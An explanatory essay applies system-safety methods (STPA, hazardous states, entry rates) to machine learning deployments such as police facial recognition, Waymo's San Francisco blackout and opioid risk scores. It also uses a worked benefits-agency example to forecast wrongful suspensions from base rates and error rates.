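# Designing organisational safeguards for large-scale machine learning systems and measuring how often hazardous states occur

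## Why an accurate model can still cause harm at scale

A machine learning system is a computer program that derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. Police forces use such systems to search photographs for a suspect's face, health services use them to score patients for risk, and a few companies use them to drive taxis. A single model may take part in millions of decisions, so even a small error rate can affect thousands of people. Organisations therefore add safeguards, such as staff who check the output, letters that tell people about a decision, and procedures for switching the model off and repairing mistakes. To design these safeguards, engineers can borrow from system safety, a discipline that studies how complex systems injure people or destroy property. Leveson and Thomas (2018) trace its theory to the missile and early warning systems of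 the 1950s and 1960s. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the discipline much of its present form.

### What 99.9% accuracy means for a city

Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, work through a short calculation about facial recognition. Suppose that a system identifies people correctly 99.9% of the time, and that somebody applies it once to each adult in New York City, about 5.4 million people by their figure. The expected number of misidentified people is then

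5,400,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 5,400.

In a laboratory test on 1,000 faces, the same system would make about one mistake, which its developer could fairly call excellent. The error rate is the same in both settings, but the system has more chances to make mistakes when it checks more faces. A system ten times as accurate would misidentify 540 people, but if its owner ran it ten times on everyone, the total would return to 5,400 misidentifications.

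A face search can match the wrong person or miss the right one. These errors harm different people, but a single accuracy figure combines them. British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent evaluation. In tests, when the database held the right person's photograph, the search returned it more than 99% of the time. That result does not reveal the false positive rates from the same testing, which Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports as 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects.

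### Losses and the states that lead to them

The number of the 5,400 New Yorkers who would be harmed depends on what people do with the false matches. System safety has separate terms for the dangerous condition and the harm, and driving illustrates both.

Suppose one car is following another on a motorway. The *loss* is an injury to somebody in either car. More generally, a loss is any outcome that the people affected or responsible have declared unacceptable. The *hazardous state* is a gap too short to stop in. Most drivers who follow too closely don't crash, because the car ahead keeps moving, but if it brakes hard, they will hit it. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings.

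An *entry* into the hazardous state occurs each time the gap shrinks below the stopping distance. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for an entry, measured here in miles driven, and the *entry rate* is entries divided by exposure. The *time in state* also matters, since a driver who drops back after two seconds runs less risk than one who stays close for an hour. A *safety constraint* turns the hazard into a requirement, in this case that the car must keep its stopping distance. A *safeguard* is anything that prevents an entry, ends the hazardous state or limits the loss, such as a speed limit, automatic brakes or a seat belt. *When Openness Fails*, a 2025 paper that applies these ideas to AI, gives the required braking distance as its example of a constraint and dashboard alerts as its example of feedback.

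Separating the hazardous state from the loss helps an organisation focus on what it can control. A driver can control the gap to the car in front, but not what that car does. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot control whether the wind blows towards a town but can prevent a release of radioactive material. A system also usually enters hazardous states more often than losses occur, so an organisation that counts these entries can act before anyone gets hurt.

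A false face match puts an innocent person into a hazardous state, and an arrest turns that state into a loss. In 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams over a sex crime after such a match and jailed him for two days. *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny* (Cranmore, 2025) quotes him saying that the man police wanted was eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter. According to the Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers defend poor New Yorkers, one police unit searched for the face in the surveillance video, and a detective reported no match. A few hours later the same detective filed a possible match from a second unit. Comparing Williams with the victim's description could have ended the hazardous state before the arrest.

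The same terms apply to an office, such as a hypothetical benefits agency whose model flags claims as suspect. The loss is that an entitled family goes without its money. The agency enters the hazardous state each time it withholds payment on a valid claim, and its exposure is the number of claims it processes. Time in state runs until somebody releases the payment. The safety constraint is that the agency must not withhold money from people entitled to it, but the constraint doesn't specify how to achieve this. Possible safeguards include having a clerk read the file before the payment stops and setting a deadline after which payment resumes.

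### Accidents in which nothing broke

In traditional hazard analysis, analysts estimate how often each component fails, then combine the estimates into a figure for the whole system. According to Leveson and Thomas, this figure is accurate only if the components operate independently, behave in the system as they do alone, and are free of feedback loops, and if analysts can examine their interactions two at a time.

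Real systems violate these assumptions. The maker of one aircraft battery calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's system for clearing smoke after such an event.

In other accidents, every part worked as designed. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines. The movement of the ferries triggered the devices, and the cars would not start in port. Ferry traffic stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The Mars Polar Lander crashed for a similar reason. Its software had to cut the descent engines when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown, but unfolding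 the legs produced false touchdown signals. This effect was known, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the ground.

Machine learning systems can cause harm even when no single component appears to have failed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong.

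*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's principle to AI: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." The ferries show why reliability is not sufficient. It is not necessary because other parts of a system can make up for an unreliable one. For example, a lift can break down every week without hurting anyone if the cabin is held in place each time.

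If safety is not a property of the individual parts, it must come from whatever governs how they behave together. Leveson therefore treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a program, a manager or a regulator, issues commands to a process, receives feedback about the results, and must keep the process within safety constraints. She and Thomas give the example of air traffic control. If every airline flew whenever it liked, too many aircraft might try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon, even if each one were airworthy. Controllers on the ground keep them apart. Dobbe stresses that control also includes laws, staff training and workplace culture. An accident means that somewhere the controls were inadequate to enforce a safety constraint. Component failures are still among the possible causes.

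### A blackout in San Francisco

The driverless taxi company Waymo had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

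*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences of Waymo cars stopping in the road during a blackout. By Waymo's count, 829 cars were operating in the area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. One stranded car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports of trouble peaked between six and eight in the evening, although Waymo had suspended service at 5:55, so the suspension did not immediately clear the roads. The agency concedes that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

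Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure". The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others. He argued that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard for a company that treats each car as independent.

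Scale had a different effect in San Francisco than in the New York calculation, which multiplies an error rate by a population. A single cause sent many cars into the same state within hours, and all of them depended on the same remote staff. A confirmation check that is a small burden for one car can therefore become a hazard for a fleet. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how large the staff would have to be.

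### Two lessons, and the case for better models

Jatho and colleagues drew two lessons for any machine learning system that affects people at scale. The first is to ask how often the system enters the hazardous states that an analysis has identified. The second is to arrange the people, rules and technology around the model so that they compensate and reduce foreseeable losses. Both lessons came from their study of the opioid risk scores that many US doctors and pharmacists consult. The New York calculation comes from a separate study in the same paper. The researchers worked from public manuals and earlier research, without direct access to a scoring system. They drew their lessons from analysing a design, and did not measure how often hazardous states occurred or test a compensating arrangement.

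Police experience with facial recognition supports the first lesson, because a count of known losses is a poor guide to how often the hazardous state occurs. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that British forces had disclosed no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. Nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that in January 2026 such an error led Thames Valley Police to arrest Alvi Choudhury over a burglary in a city he had never visited and hold him for almost ten hours. The Home Office had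 described checks by a trained operator and an investigating officer as standing safeguards.

Joshua Kroll, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, has since restated its argument more sharply with three co-authors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system that causes harm is unsafe at any level of model performance. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model ranks true cases above false ones. Taken literally, the statement is nearly true by definition. The paper's substantive claim is that a high score cannot establish safety, and it offers two kinds of evidence. First, a model may perform well at the wrong task. One US health model used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less money is spent for the same conditions. Second, better performance may itself enable harm,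 as when more accurate recognition makes surveillance more effective.

A model that classifies more reliably makes fewer misclassifications, as Kroll and colleagues partly acknowledge. In the New York example, moving from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy would spare 4,860 people a false identification, which few human safeguards could match. The Home Office has bought a new search algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. Better models belong among the safeguards, but the public benefits only if organisations use them well. The British search tool allows a direct comparison because its setting changed while the algorithm stayed the same.

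After learning of the bias in September 2024, police chiefs raised the confidence threshold, the score a photograph must reach before the search returns it as a possible match. Wilding and Boffey found that this greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. Some of the lost leads may have pointed to the right person, but Wilding and Boffey do not say how many did, or how many innocent people the higher threshold had kept out of the results.

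## Define the losses and the hazardous states

When British police chiefs changed the threshold for face searches, they could count the searches that produced a possible match. To weigh those leads against the harm to innocent people, they also needed to define that harm and the state that leads to it. Analysts write such definitions in the first step of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas describe in the *STPA Handbook*. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, look for commands that could cause a hazardous state, and ask why somebody might give them. John Thomas and colleagues at MIT have used STPA to examine health information technology at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

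### From losses to hazardous states

The analysts start by listing everyone with a stake in the system. They ask what each one values, and turn each value into a loss. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a Dutch model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The losses were death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and a breach of patient privacy. These are not equally serious, so Leveson and Thomas allow the people involved to rank them. They also advise analysts to write down any loss they exclude. A loss should not mention a cause such as "human error", because the analysts have not yet looked for causes.

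Before naming the hazardous states, the analysts draw a boundary around the parts of the system that its designers can at least partly control. A boundary around the model alone is usually too narrow. In the sepsis study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew separate boundaries around data collection, model development and clinical use. One hazardous state they named is a clinician misdiagnosing a baby. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this state, because a clinician can misread or over-trust an alert even when the model performs acceptably. They also studied an artificial pancreas for people with diabetes and drew a boundary around its daily operation, because that is when an algorithm sets the insulin dose without a person's approval.

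A wide search can produce more losses and hazards than a team can use. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used the language model GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups with a stake in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The model processed all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Some results were useful surprises, such as the app recommending trails during hazardous conditions. Another entry, that the system lacks a central dashboard, describes a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous condition. Leveson and Thomas suggest that teams start grouping hazards once they have more than about seven to ten, and this still takes human judgement.

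### Opioid scores and police face searches

Jatho and colleagues followed these steps for two systems that already affect many people. Most US states have a programme that requires doctors and pharmacists to check a patient's risk score for drug misuse before they prescribe or dispense certain drugs. Five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA specialist analysed a notional version of such a programme from public documents, without access to a real scoring system. The team included no doctor, pharmacist or patient, and the researchers acknowledge that a team's expertise limits what an STPA can find.

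They first listed more than thirty losses, many of which overlapped. A pharmacy might turn a patient away, for example, or a doctor might dismiss one. The team reduced the list to five groups:

- death, injury or disability
- unequal benefit or harm between social groups
- social or economic injury, such as a lost job
- damage to the quality of healthcare
- pressure on patients towards crime or unsafe treatment

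They then identified 11 hazardous states and linked each one to the groups of losses that could follow. Six of the 11 appear below.

| Hazardous state | Groups of losses that could follow, out of five |
|---|---|
| Doctors over-prescribe | 2 |
| Doctors under-prescribe | 3 |
| A patient's score is too high | 4 |
| A patient's score is too low | 2 |
| A doctor or pharmacist abandons a patient | 4 |
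| Somebody leaks a score | 5 |

A score that is too high can lead to more kinds of loss than one that is too low. A team concerned only with catching drug misuse could easily miss this. However, the number of kinds of loss does not measure severity, so a leaked score, which can lead to every kind, is not necessarily the most dangerous state on the list.

The analysis also found that the programmes and the score have different purposes. The programmes are meant to reduce addiction and prevent overdoses. According to Jatho and colleagues, the score is meant to minimise *diversion*, the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs, or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. Reducing diversion may not reduce overdose deaths, and could increase them if patients who lose their prescriptions turn to illegal drugs, which come without a doctor's supervision or a known dose. Jatho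 and colleagues point out that diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the programmes, while the overall rate of overdose deaths rose, according to figures published in January 2022. These trends do not show that the scores caused any deaths, because the illegal drug supply was changing in the same years.

The case warrants caution for two other reasons. The researchers had to infer the score's target from documents, and they report that the state manuals describe key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death". Other researchers had already found the mismatch after considerable work, so although this team found it in the first steps of STPA, the case cannot show that a team with no prior knowledge would have found it as quickly.

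Jatho and colleagues cite high error rates, but some hazardous states can occur even when the scores are accurate. The programmes add up the scores of each doctor's patients, which puts pressure on doctors whose patients score highly. A doctor may then refuse a patient the most effective treatment to protect their own rating.

Four machine learning researchers and an STPA specialist based the study of police facial recognition on patents, company descriptions, legal requirements and government testimony, again without direct access to the police version of the system. They separated losses to society, such as a loss of justice, from losses to individuals, such as a missed job after a wrongful arrest. They identified 21 hazardous states and 32 *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that create a hazardous state when given, withheld, mistimed or given in the wrong amount. The study concentrated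 on developers' decisions and paid less attention to what officers do with a match, which was decisive in the arrest of Trevis Williams.

### Wording a state so that somebody can count it

The police list includes "wrongful warrant issuance", which a researcher could count by checking warrants against case outcomes. It also includes "investigator cognitive bias" and "operator error / training deficiency", which are causes of hazardous states and leave no obvious record. This difference matters a great deal for measuring how often weaknesses in a design lead to danger, though it matters little for finding them.

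Leveson and Thomas say that a hazard description should name the system, the condition to prevent and the losses that could follow, as in "aircraft violate minimum separation standards", with a list of losses attached. "Aircraft in flight" does not qualify, even though flying can lead to a crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. The description should also avoid the word "unsafe", since its purpose is to explain what "unsafe" means. Even practised analysts can write vague descriptions. The guide that accompanies the study by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon uses COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as an example, and one hazard it lists is that the judge "misuses the system". Two people reading the same court file could easily disagree about whether that happened.

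Besides this formula, a countable state needs an entry condition, so that everyone counts the same events; an exit condition, so that time in the state can be measured; and a record of when each condition was met. The definition should not rest on the model's score alone, because a score does not show what happened to a person. If the definition used only the score, an organisation could improve its figures by moving a threshold without changing how it treats people.

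The invented benefits agency is an example of how to apply these rules. Its staff can suspend payment while they investigate a flagged claim. The table compares two ways of describing what might go wrong.

| | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous state | The model gives an honest claimant a high risk score | The agency suspends a correct claim |
| Entry | The score passes the current threshold | The agency stops payment to somebody who is entitled to the full amount |
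| Exit | None | The agency releases the withheld money |
| Record | The model's log | The payment ledger for both dates, and a review or appeal that confirms the claim was correct |
| Linked loss | None | An entitled family goes without its money |

The poor wording includes flags that a clerk dismisses within a minute, which do the claimant no harm. It leaves out correct claims that a clerk suspends on a hunch, although those families are just as short of money. The agency should still log the model's scores, because they help to explain why the agency enters the hazardous state.

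If the invented agency suspends a correct claim on Tuesday and releases it on Thursday, a family due to be paid on Friday still receives its money on time. If the suspension lasts until the following week, the family may miss its rent. The agency already has a safety constraint against withholding money from entitled people, and it can therefore add a second that requires it to discover any mistaken suspension and release the money before the next payment is due. Leveson and Thomas recommend this kind of constraint for limiting losses once a hazardous state has occurred.

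The word "correct" in the definition is difficult to apply. The agency does not know whether a claim is correct on the day it stops the payment, so it can only confirm afterwards that it entered the hazardous state. It should judge the claim by the facts on that day, or a later change in the family's income could make a mistaken suspension look justified. It must also decide how to treat small errors. If a claimant is overpaid by £5 a month, the claim is not fully correct, but stopping the whole payment could still leave the family without food. The agency could cover such cases with a separate state, "the agency withholds more than the amount in dispute".

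Besides wrongful suspensions, the list needs a state for the opposite mistake, "the agency pays a claim to somebody who is not entitled to it", linked to the loss of public money. Otherwise, the agency could bring the count to zero by never suspending anything. Including both states makes the trade-off visible, but it does not determine how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable for each fraudulent claim stopped.

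### Who decides what counts as a loss

Leveson and Thomas say that managers, regulators or customers may define the losses. In a benefits system, these groups may not include the people with most to lose. A manager might think first of fraud and bad publicity, while a claimant might think of rent or the weeks spent trying to reach somebody by phone.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried to involve a wider range of people in studying Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules written from legislation and does not learn from examples, but its mistakes can harm claimants in the same way. The eight participants were four municipal staff, two members of an ombudsman's office, which handles citizens' disputes with the city, and two members of civil society organisations.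 Six of them corrected and extended a map of the system in workshops.

Each group noticed different gaps. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission the tool and approve its use. The civil society members added more routes for complaints and asked what happens to incident reports. Staff from the ombudsman's office added least, and doubted that such a map could help them understand how a decision affects a citizen. One of them said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. But one also suggested that personal data might be out of date, and the researchers developed this into a path to a wrongful denial, in which the tool makes a wrong recommendation based on old data, a caseworker trusts it, and an eligible person gets nothing.

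The losses in the final analysis included the denial of benefits and the inability to contest a decision. A claimant who cannot contest a denial also stays in the hazardous state for longer. The researchers found that the city did not track error metrics for the tool, so it had no basis for saying in its impact assessment that the errors that do happen are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

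The study was small, and its participants did not vote on which losses to include. They worked on the map, and the researchers then carried out the full STPA. No claimants or caseworkers took part. De Troya and colleagues chose intermediaries because these people understand both the system and those it affects. Intermediaries are a reasonable substitute when claimants have little time or fear the consequences of speaking up, but they mostly meet people who complain and may know little about those who give up.

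*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. It adapted an older form of hazard analysis to look for unfair treatment in recruitment at a machinery company and a public university. Staff described how hiring worked, and outside specialists helped to identify and assess the hazards, which affected up to 27% of the steps and other elements in the process. The staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and found most of the proposed remedies appropriate, although they expected practical obstacles. Their agreement is evidence that the hazards were realistic, but not that the list was complete from the point of view of rejected applicants, whom the researchers did not ask.

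For the invented agency, a sensible group would include claimants, welfare advisers, caseworkers and the staff who run the payment system. The advisers might point out that suspending a benefit can also stop free school meals, a loss that would not appear in the agency's accounts. Someone with authority over the agency must settle disagreements and should publish the reasons for leaving out a loss.

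### How far the results depend on the analysts

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*) interviewed 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They described STPA and an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each part or step can fail, then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection. The analysts multiply the three scores to decide which failures to tackle first. An analyst applying FMEA to the invented agency might start with a wrong risk score, whereas one using STPA would start with a family that has no money.

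Most interviewees welcomed the structure that both methods offer, and many liked that STPA starts from people and losses. They had more trouble imagining how to carry it out. Some did not know where to draw the system's boundary, and one research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire system. Others doubted that they could estimate the likelihood of a social harm, as the older method requires. Interviewees also asked how either method would work for a model with no defined use, such as a large language model.

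Participants also said that their teams had blind spots, and that product teams were reluctant to spend time finding and briefing outside experts. A product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions, as the interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method and ten discussing it, and none of the participants had expertise in safety engineering. The interviews show why companies might resist hazard analysis, but not how well it works once a team has learned it.

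Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that an analyst's values affect which losses and social factors enter the analysis. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists. In their own three cases, the lead author did the analysis, then checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Two independent teams would provide a stronger test, because a hazardous state found by only one team would suggest that others remain undiscovered. Agreement between the teams would still not prove that the list was complete. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a study of how people could lose control of AI systems, notes that no known technique can guarantee finding every hazard.

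A good list of hazardous states also does not settle whether anyone should build the system. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Hazard analysis might make it marginally safer, but would not address the objection that a machine should not do this at all. Similarly, the invented agency could define a wrongful suspension perfectly and still have to justify scoring its claimants for suspicion.

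## Forecast how often each hazardous state will occur

With only a list of hazardous states, an organisation cannot tell how many reviewers to hire or which state deserves attention first. Before launch, it can make a rough forecast from four quantities:

- *N*, the exposure, is the number of cases the model will score.
- *p*, the base rate, is the share of those cases that truly have the condition the model looks for.
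- *s*, the sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model flags.
- *f*, the false positive rate, is the share of all other cases that the model flags by mistake.

The expected results are then

right flags = N × p × s

wrong flags = N × (1 − p) × f

missed cases = N × p × (1 − s)

share of flags that are right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

Statisticians call the last quantity the *positive predictive value*, or *precision*. It does not depend on N.

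### A forecast for the invented agency

Suppose the invented benefits agency processes 1,000,000 claims a year and 2% of them are improper. Its model flags 80% of the improper claims and 3% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct claims | 29,400 | 950,600 | 980,000 |
| All claims | 45,400 | 954,600 | 1,000,000 |

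Only about 35% of the flags are right, although the model clears 97% of correct claims. Correct claims outnumber improper ones by 49 to 1, so the 3% that are wrongly flagged still outnumber the improper claims the model catches. Catching every improper claim would raise the share of right flags only to about 40%, because the 29,400 wrong flags would remain. Cutting the false positive rate from 3% to 1% would reduce the wrong flags to 9,800 and make 62% of all flags right.

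The base rate is often the least certain of the four quantities, because an agency knows only about the improper claims it has found. If the true base rate were 1%, the same model would produce 8,000 correct flags and 29,700 incorrect ones, so only 21% of its flags would be correct.

A wrong flag becomes an entry only if the agency suspends the claim, so the forecast must also include *q*, the share of wrong flags on which staff suspend the claim. It must also include *h*, the number of correct claims that staff suspend without a flag.

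expected entries = N × (1 − p) × f × q + h

If staff stopped payment on every flagged claim, they would wrongly suspend 29,400 claims a year, plus any they suspended on a hunch. If clerks first dismissed half of the wrong flags, the figure would fall to 14,700. The agency can only guess at *q* until it tests its clerks.

The agency can also forecast how many families will be in the hazardous state on an average day by multiplying the number of entries per day by the average time in the state. With 29,400 entries a year and three weeks to correct each one, about 1,700 families would be without their money at any moment. Correcting each mistake in one week would reduce this to about 560 without changing the model.

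### What opioid scores produced

Jatho and colleagues drew their lesson about counting hazardous states partly from the work of Angela Kilby, an economist who studied opioid risk scores. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes how she tried to simulate NarxCare, the commercial software behind most state prescription programmes. The company had not published its formula, so Kilby trained a model on insurance records from 2005 to 2012, covering about 7 million people insured through their employers. She hid the diagnoses of opioid use disorder (addiction) and checked whether the model could find them.

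Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, 11% had the diagnosis. Jatho and colleagues report that this group contained 37% of all cases. For every million patients, the top 1% is 10,000 people, of whom 1,100 have the diagnosis and 8,900 are wrongly flagged. If those 1,100 are 37% of all cases, there are about 3,000 cases in total, and the model misses about 1,900. The implied false positive rate is only 0.9%, but roughly eight of every nine flags are wrong.

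A lower threshold finds more cases but produces many more wrong flags. When Kilby flagged the top 5% of patients, fewer than 5% of the flags were right, so there were more than 47,500 wrong flags per million patients.

Kilby's model was not NarxCare, and it used different data. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, reconstructed NarxCare more closely by following its technical specifications and using prescription-monitoring records as well as insurance claims. Their models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, against a reported benchmark of 0.75. Some of that gap may come from the reconstruction, but outsiders cannot tell how much while the algorithm remains secret.

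A recent evaluation avoids this problem by testing a score that clinics use. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, offers a score that predicts whether a patient will develop opioid use disorder or overdose. *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of General Internal Medicine*) tested it on 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. None had a diagnosis at the start, and the study followed each patient for 12 months after a score.

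In that time 2,362 patients received a diagnosis or overdosed. The score had flagged 185 of them, or 7.8%, and missed 2,177. It had also flagged 2,480 patients who had neither outcome, so 6.9% of the patients it flagged went on to have one. The table scales both sets of results to a million patients.

| Per million patients | Kilby's model, top 1% | Epic's score |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 3,000 | 3,400 |
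| Flags | 10,000 | 3,800 |
| Wrong flags | 8,900 | 3,500 |
| Missed cases | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 7% |

Epic's score produced fewer wrong flags but missed more cases. The comparison does not show which model is better, because the patients, the years and the predicted outcomes all differed.

Hooker and colleagues nevertheless rated the Epic score's discrimination as excellent, with a c-statistic (another name for the AUC) of 0.815. This means the score would rank a randomly chosen patient who had an event above a randomly chosen patient who did not about 81.5% of the time. The c-statistic summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a clinic that flags patients uses only one. An organisation therefore cannot forecast entries from a c-statistic, and should ask the supplier for the sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold it will use.

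The invented agency should also check what the supplier means by these terms. Anson's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* gives the Epic score a false positive rate of 92.2%, but that figure is the share of events that the score missed. The share of flags that were wrong is 93%, and the false positive rate, as defined above, is 0.35%. If the agency used 92.2% as *f* in its formula, it would forecast about 900,000 wrong flags a year.

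### When the conditions behind a forecast change

All these formulas assume that the model will perform in use as it did in testing. Epic's designers expected about one in ten flagged patients to have an event, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, but Hooker and colleagues found that about one in 14 did. The designers trained the score on data from 2015 to 2018, and the drugs in circulation and the ways people use them have since changed. We cannot tell from the evaluation how much of the shortfall these changes explain.

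Moving a model to another place can have a similar effect. Al Faysal, Lo-Ciganic and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm*, trained a model on patients in Florida and nearby states to predict opioid use disorder over the next three months, then applied it without retraining to a Pennsylvania health system with older and less diverse patients. The c-statistic fell from 0.879 to 0.756. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share of flags that were correct fell from 3.26% to 2.52%, although the condition was slightly more common in Pennsylvania. This top tenth contained 68% of the cases in the original data, but the Pennsylvania figures imply that it contained fewer than half there.

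An organisation can put its own base rate into the formulas, but it also needs to test the model on its own cases, because sensitivity and the false positive rate can change too. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues found that public studies of NarxCare's overdose score had covered only some patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, while the software was reportedly in use in all 50 states (*A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, 2023).

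An average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 10% of the invented agency's claimants have irregular earnings, and the model wrongly flags 12% of their correct claims but only 2% of everyone else's. If improper claims are equally common in both groups, the overall false positive rate is still 3% and the total number of wrong flags is still 29,400. But 11,760 of them, or 40%, fall on the claimants with irregular earnings. The agency should therefore make a separate forecast for each group that it has reason to think the model treats differently.

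Real scores vary in this way. McElfresh and colleagues report that STORM, a risk score for US veterans, predicts less well for older, non-white or female veterans. In the Florida data, Al Faysal and colleagues found that their model missed cases among Black patients more often than among white patients at most thresholds. At the threshold for the top tenth, the ratio of the two miss rates was 1.23, just inside the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that they accepted as fair. In Pennsylvania, error rates were similar across racial groups, but the model missed more cases among older patients than among young adults. So a fairness test in one population is weak evidence about fairness in another.

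People may also change their behaviour once a score exists. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target. Jatho and colleagues use it to explain how doctors and pharmacists could come to abandon patients, one of the hazardous states on their list. WIRED describes several such cases. Ryan Ward, a Florida man with a very high overdose score, tried to collect buprenorphine, a treatment that at least halves the death rate from opioid addiction. Six pharmacies turned him away before a seventh agreed to help. The basic formula counts one flag for Ward, although six pharmacies refused him. It also counts no harm when a flagged patient really is at high risk, even though refusing this drug to such a patient may be especially dangerous.

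The New York Times' *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* (2024) reports a related objection from Kilby. The scores estimate a person's lifetime risk of addiction, but a doctor needs to know whether the next prescription will change that risk. A forecast of how often patients will be flagged correctly or incorrectly therefore cannot show how many would benefit from losing a prescription.

Al Faysal and colleagues argue that a low share of correct flags is acceptable if doctors respond with support, such as closer follow-up, rather than by refusing treatment. This is reasonable when a flagged patient gets an extra appointment, but the researchers have not yet tested their model in clinics. McElfresh and colleagues note that some providers already cite prescription records as grounds for refusing or discharging patients. An organisation should therefore base *q* on what its staff do with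 a flag rather than on what the manual recommends.

These responses can also distort later measurements of accuracy. An evaluator will count a flag as wrong if it leads to treatment that prevents an overdose, and as right if it leads a doctor to cut off a patient who then overdoses on street drugs. Misusing a score could therefore make it seem more accurate.

### Leveson's objection to estimating likelihood

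Some safety engineers doubt that anyone should make such forecasts. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, accepts that past data can support an estimate when a system and its use have hardly changed. But new systems lack such data, and analysts often leave out human error, bad decisions and sometimes software because they have no sound way to assign these a probability. Many of these errors are not random, as with the anti-theft devices that stranded rental cars at the ferry port.

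Leveson's example of a failed estimate is the Boeing 787 battery described earlier. Its two malfunctions occurred within the first 52,000 flight hours, a rate about 385 times the expected one per 10 million hours. If the estimate had been correct and the malfunctions independent, the probability of two or more in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

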